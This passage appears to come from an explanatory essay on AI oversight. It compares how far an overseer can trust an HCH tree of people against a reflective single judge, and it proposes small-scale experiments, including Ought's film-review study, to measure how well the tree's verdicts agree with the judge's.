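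Carlsmith concludes that the actual person has to choose how far to trust each of these advisers. On this view, the tree and the reflective judge both give advice, and the overseer's decision to accept it is part of what gives it authority. The tree has an advantage here because an ordinary copy of Hugh writes its final answer and can show the overseer the reasons he read. A judge who has changed over thousands of years may be unable to explain their reasons to the person they used to be.

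If both advisers agree, the overseer can be more confident, since they are likely to go wrong in different ways. If they disagree, it makes sense to avoid irreversible actions while looking for the cause. Refusing to act can also do harm, for example if the AI system has proposed a treatment for a deadly disease. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring to a process they don't understand. An overseer who is certain that torture is wrong shouldn't drop this conviction because a tree, or a judge, gave a surprising answer.

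### How to compare the two verdicts

Researchers could test much of this on a small scale, using questions that involve both facts and values, such as whether a city should approve a risky but useful factory. For each question, one person would have 40 hours to read, ask experts and reach a verdict. A tree of people with 15 minutes each would work on the same question with the same documents, and each person would see only their own subquestion. The tree should get at least 40 hours in total, and preferably several times more, because HCH puts no limit on the number of copies.

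The tree shouldn't be expected to agree with the single judge every time, since two single judges wouldn't always agree with each other. To measure how often they would, the researchers would need a second person to spend 40 hours on each question. If the two judges agreed on 80% of the questions and the tree agreed with a judge on 70%, the ten-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of splitting the questions. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would require roughly 300 questions for each comparison.

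Recording each judge's view after one, ten and forty hours would also help. If the tree usually agreed with the judges' early views, the later changes would be worth examining. Researchers could show the tree's verdict and the judge's later one, with the reasons for each, to the judge and to people who hadn't worked on the question. Judges who changed their minds on reading the tree's reasons had probably overlooked something. If a judge understood those reasons and still disagreed, the cause might be a difference in values.

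People can't be copied, so the members of the tree would differ in knowledge and values from one another and from the judge. Researchers could avoid this by using the same AI model for every role. One instance would work through the whole case, and many fresh instances would each see a piece. This would isolate the effect of splitting the case, but a language model's values may not change with reflection the way a person's do.

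Of Ought's experiments, the one on film reviews comes closest to such a comparison. It scored answers against the opinion of an expert who had read the whole review, so its accuracy figures measure how often a group whose members each saw a single step agreed with one informed reader. The settings favoured rejecting claims, so the errors are weak evidence of which way a tree would lean in general.

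The individual estimates are more informative. Experts thought their false claims were more obviously false than the judges did. Judges gave consistently high estimates to some true claims, but they didn't give consistently low estimates to any false claim. The experts, who had read the whole review, could see that a claim was wrong, while judges who saw only one step of the argument were unsure. But the review was short, and the claims were about what the reviewer meant. A comparison after weeks of reflection on a question about what someone ought to do would be a much harder test.
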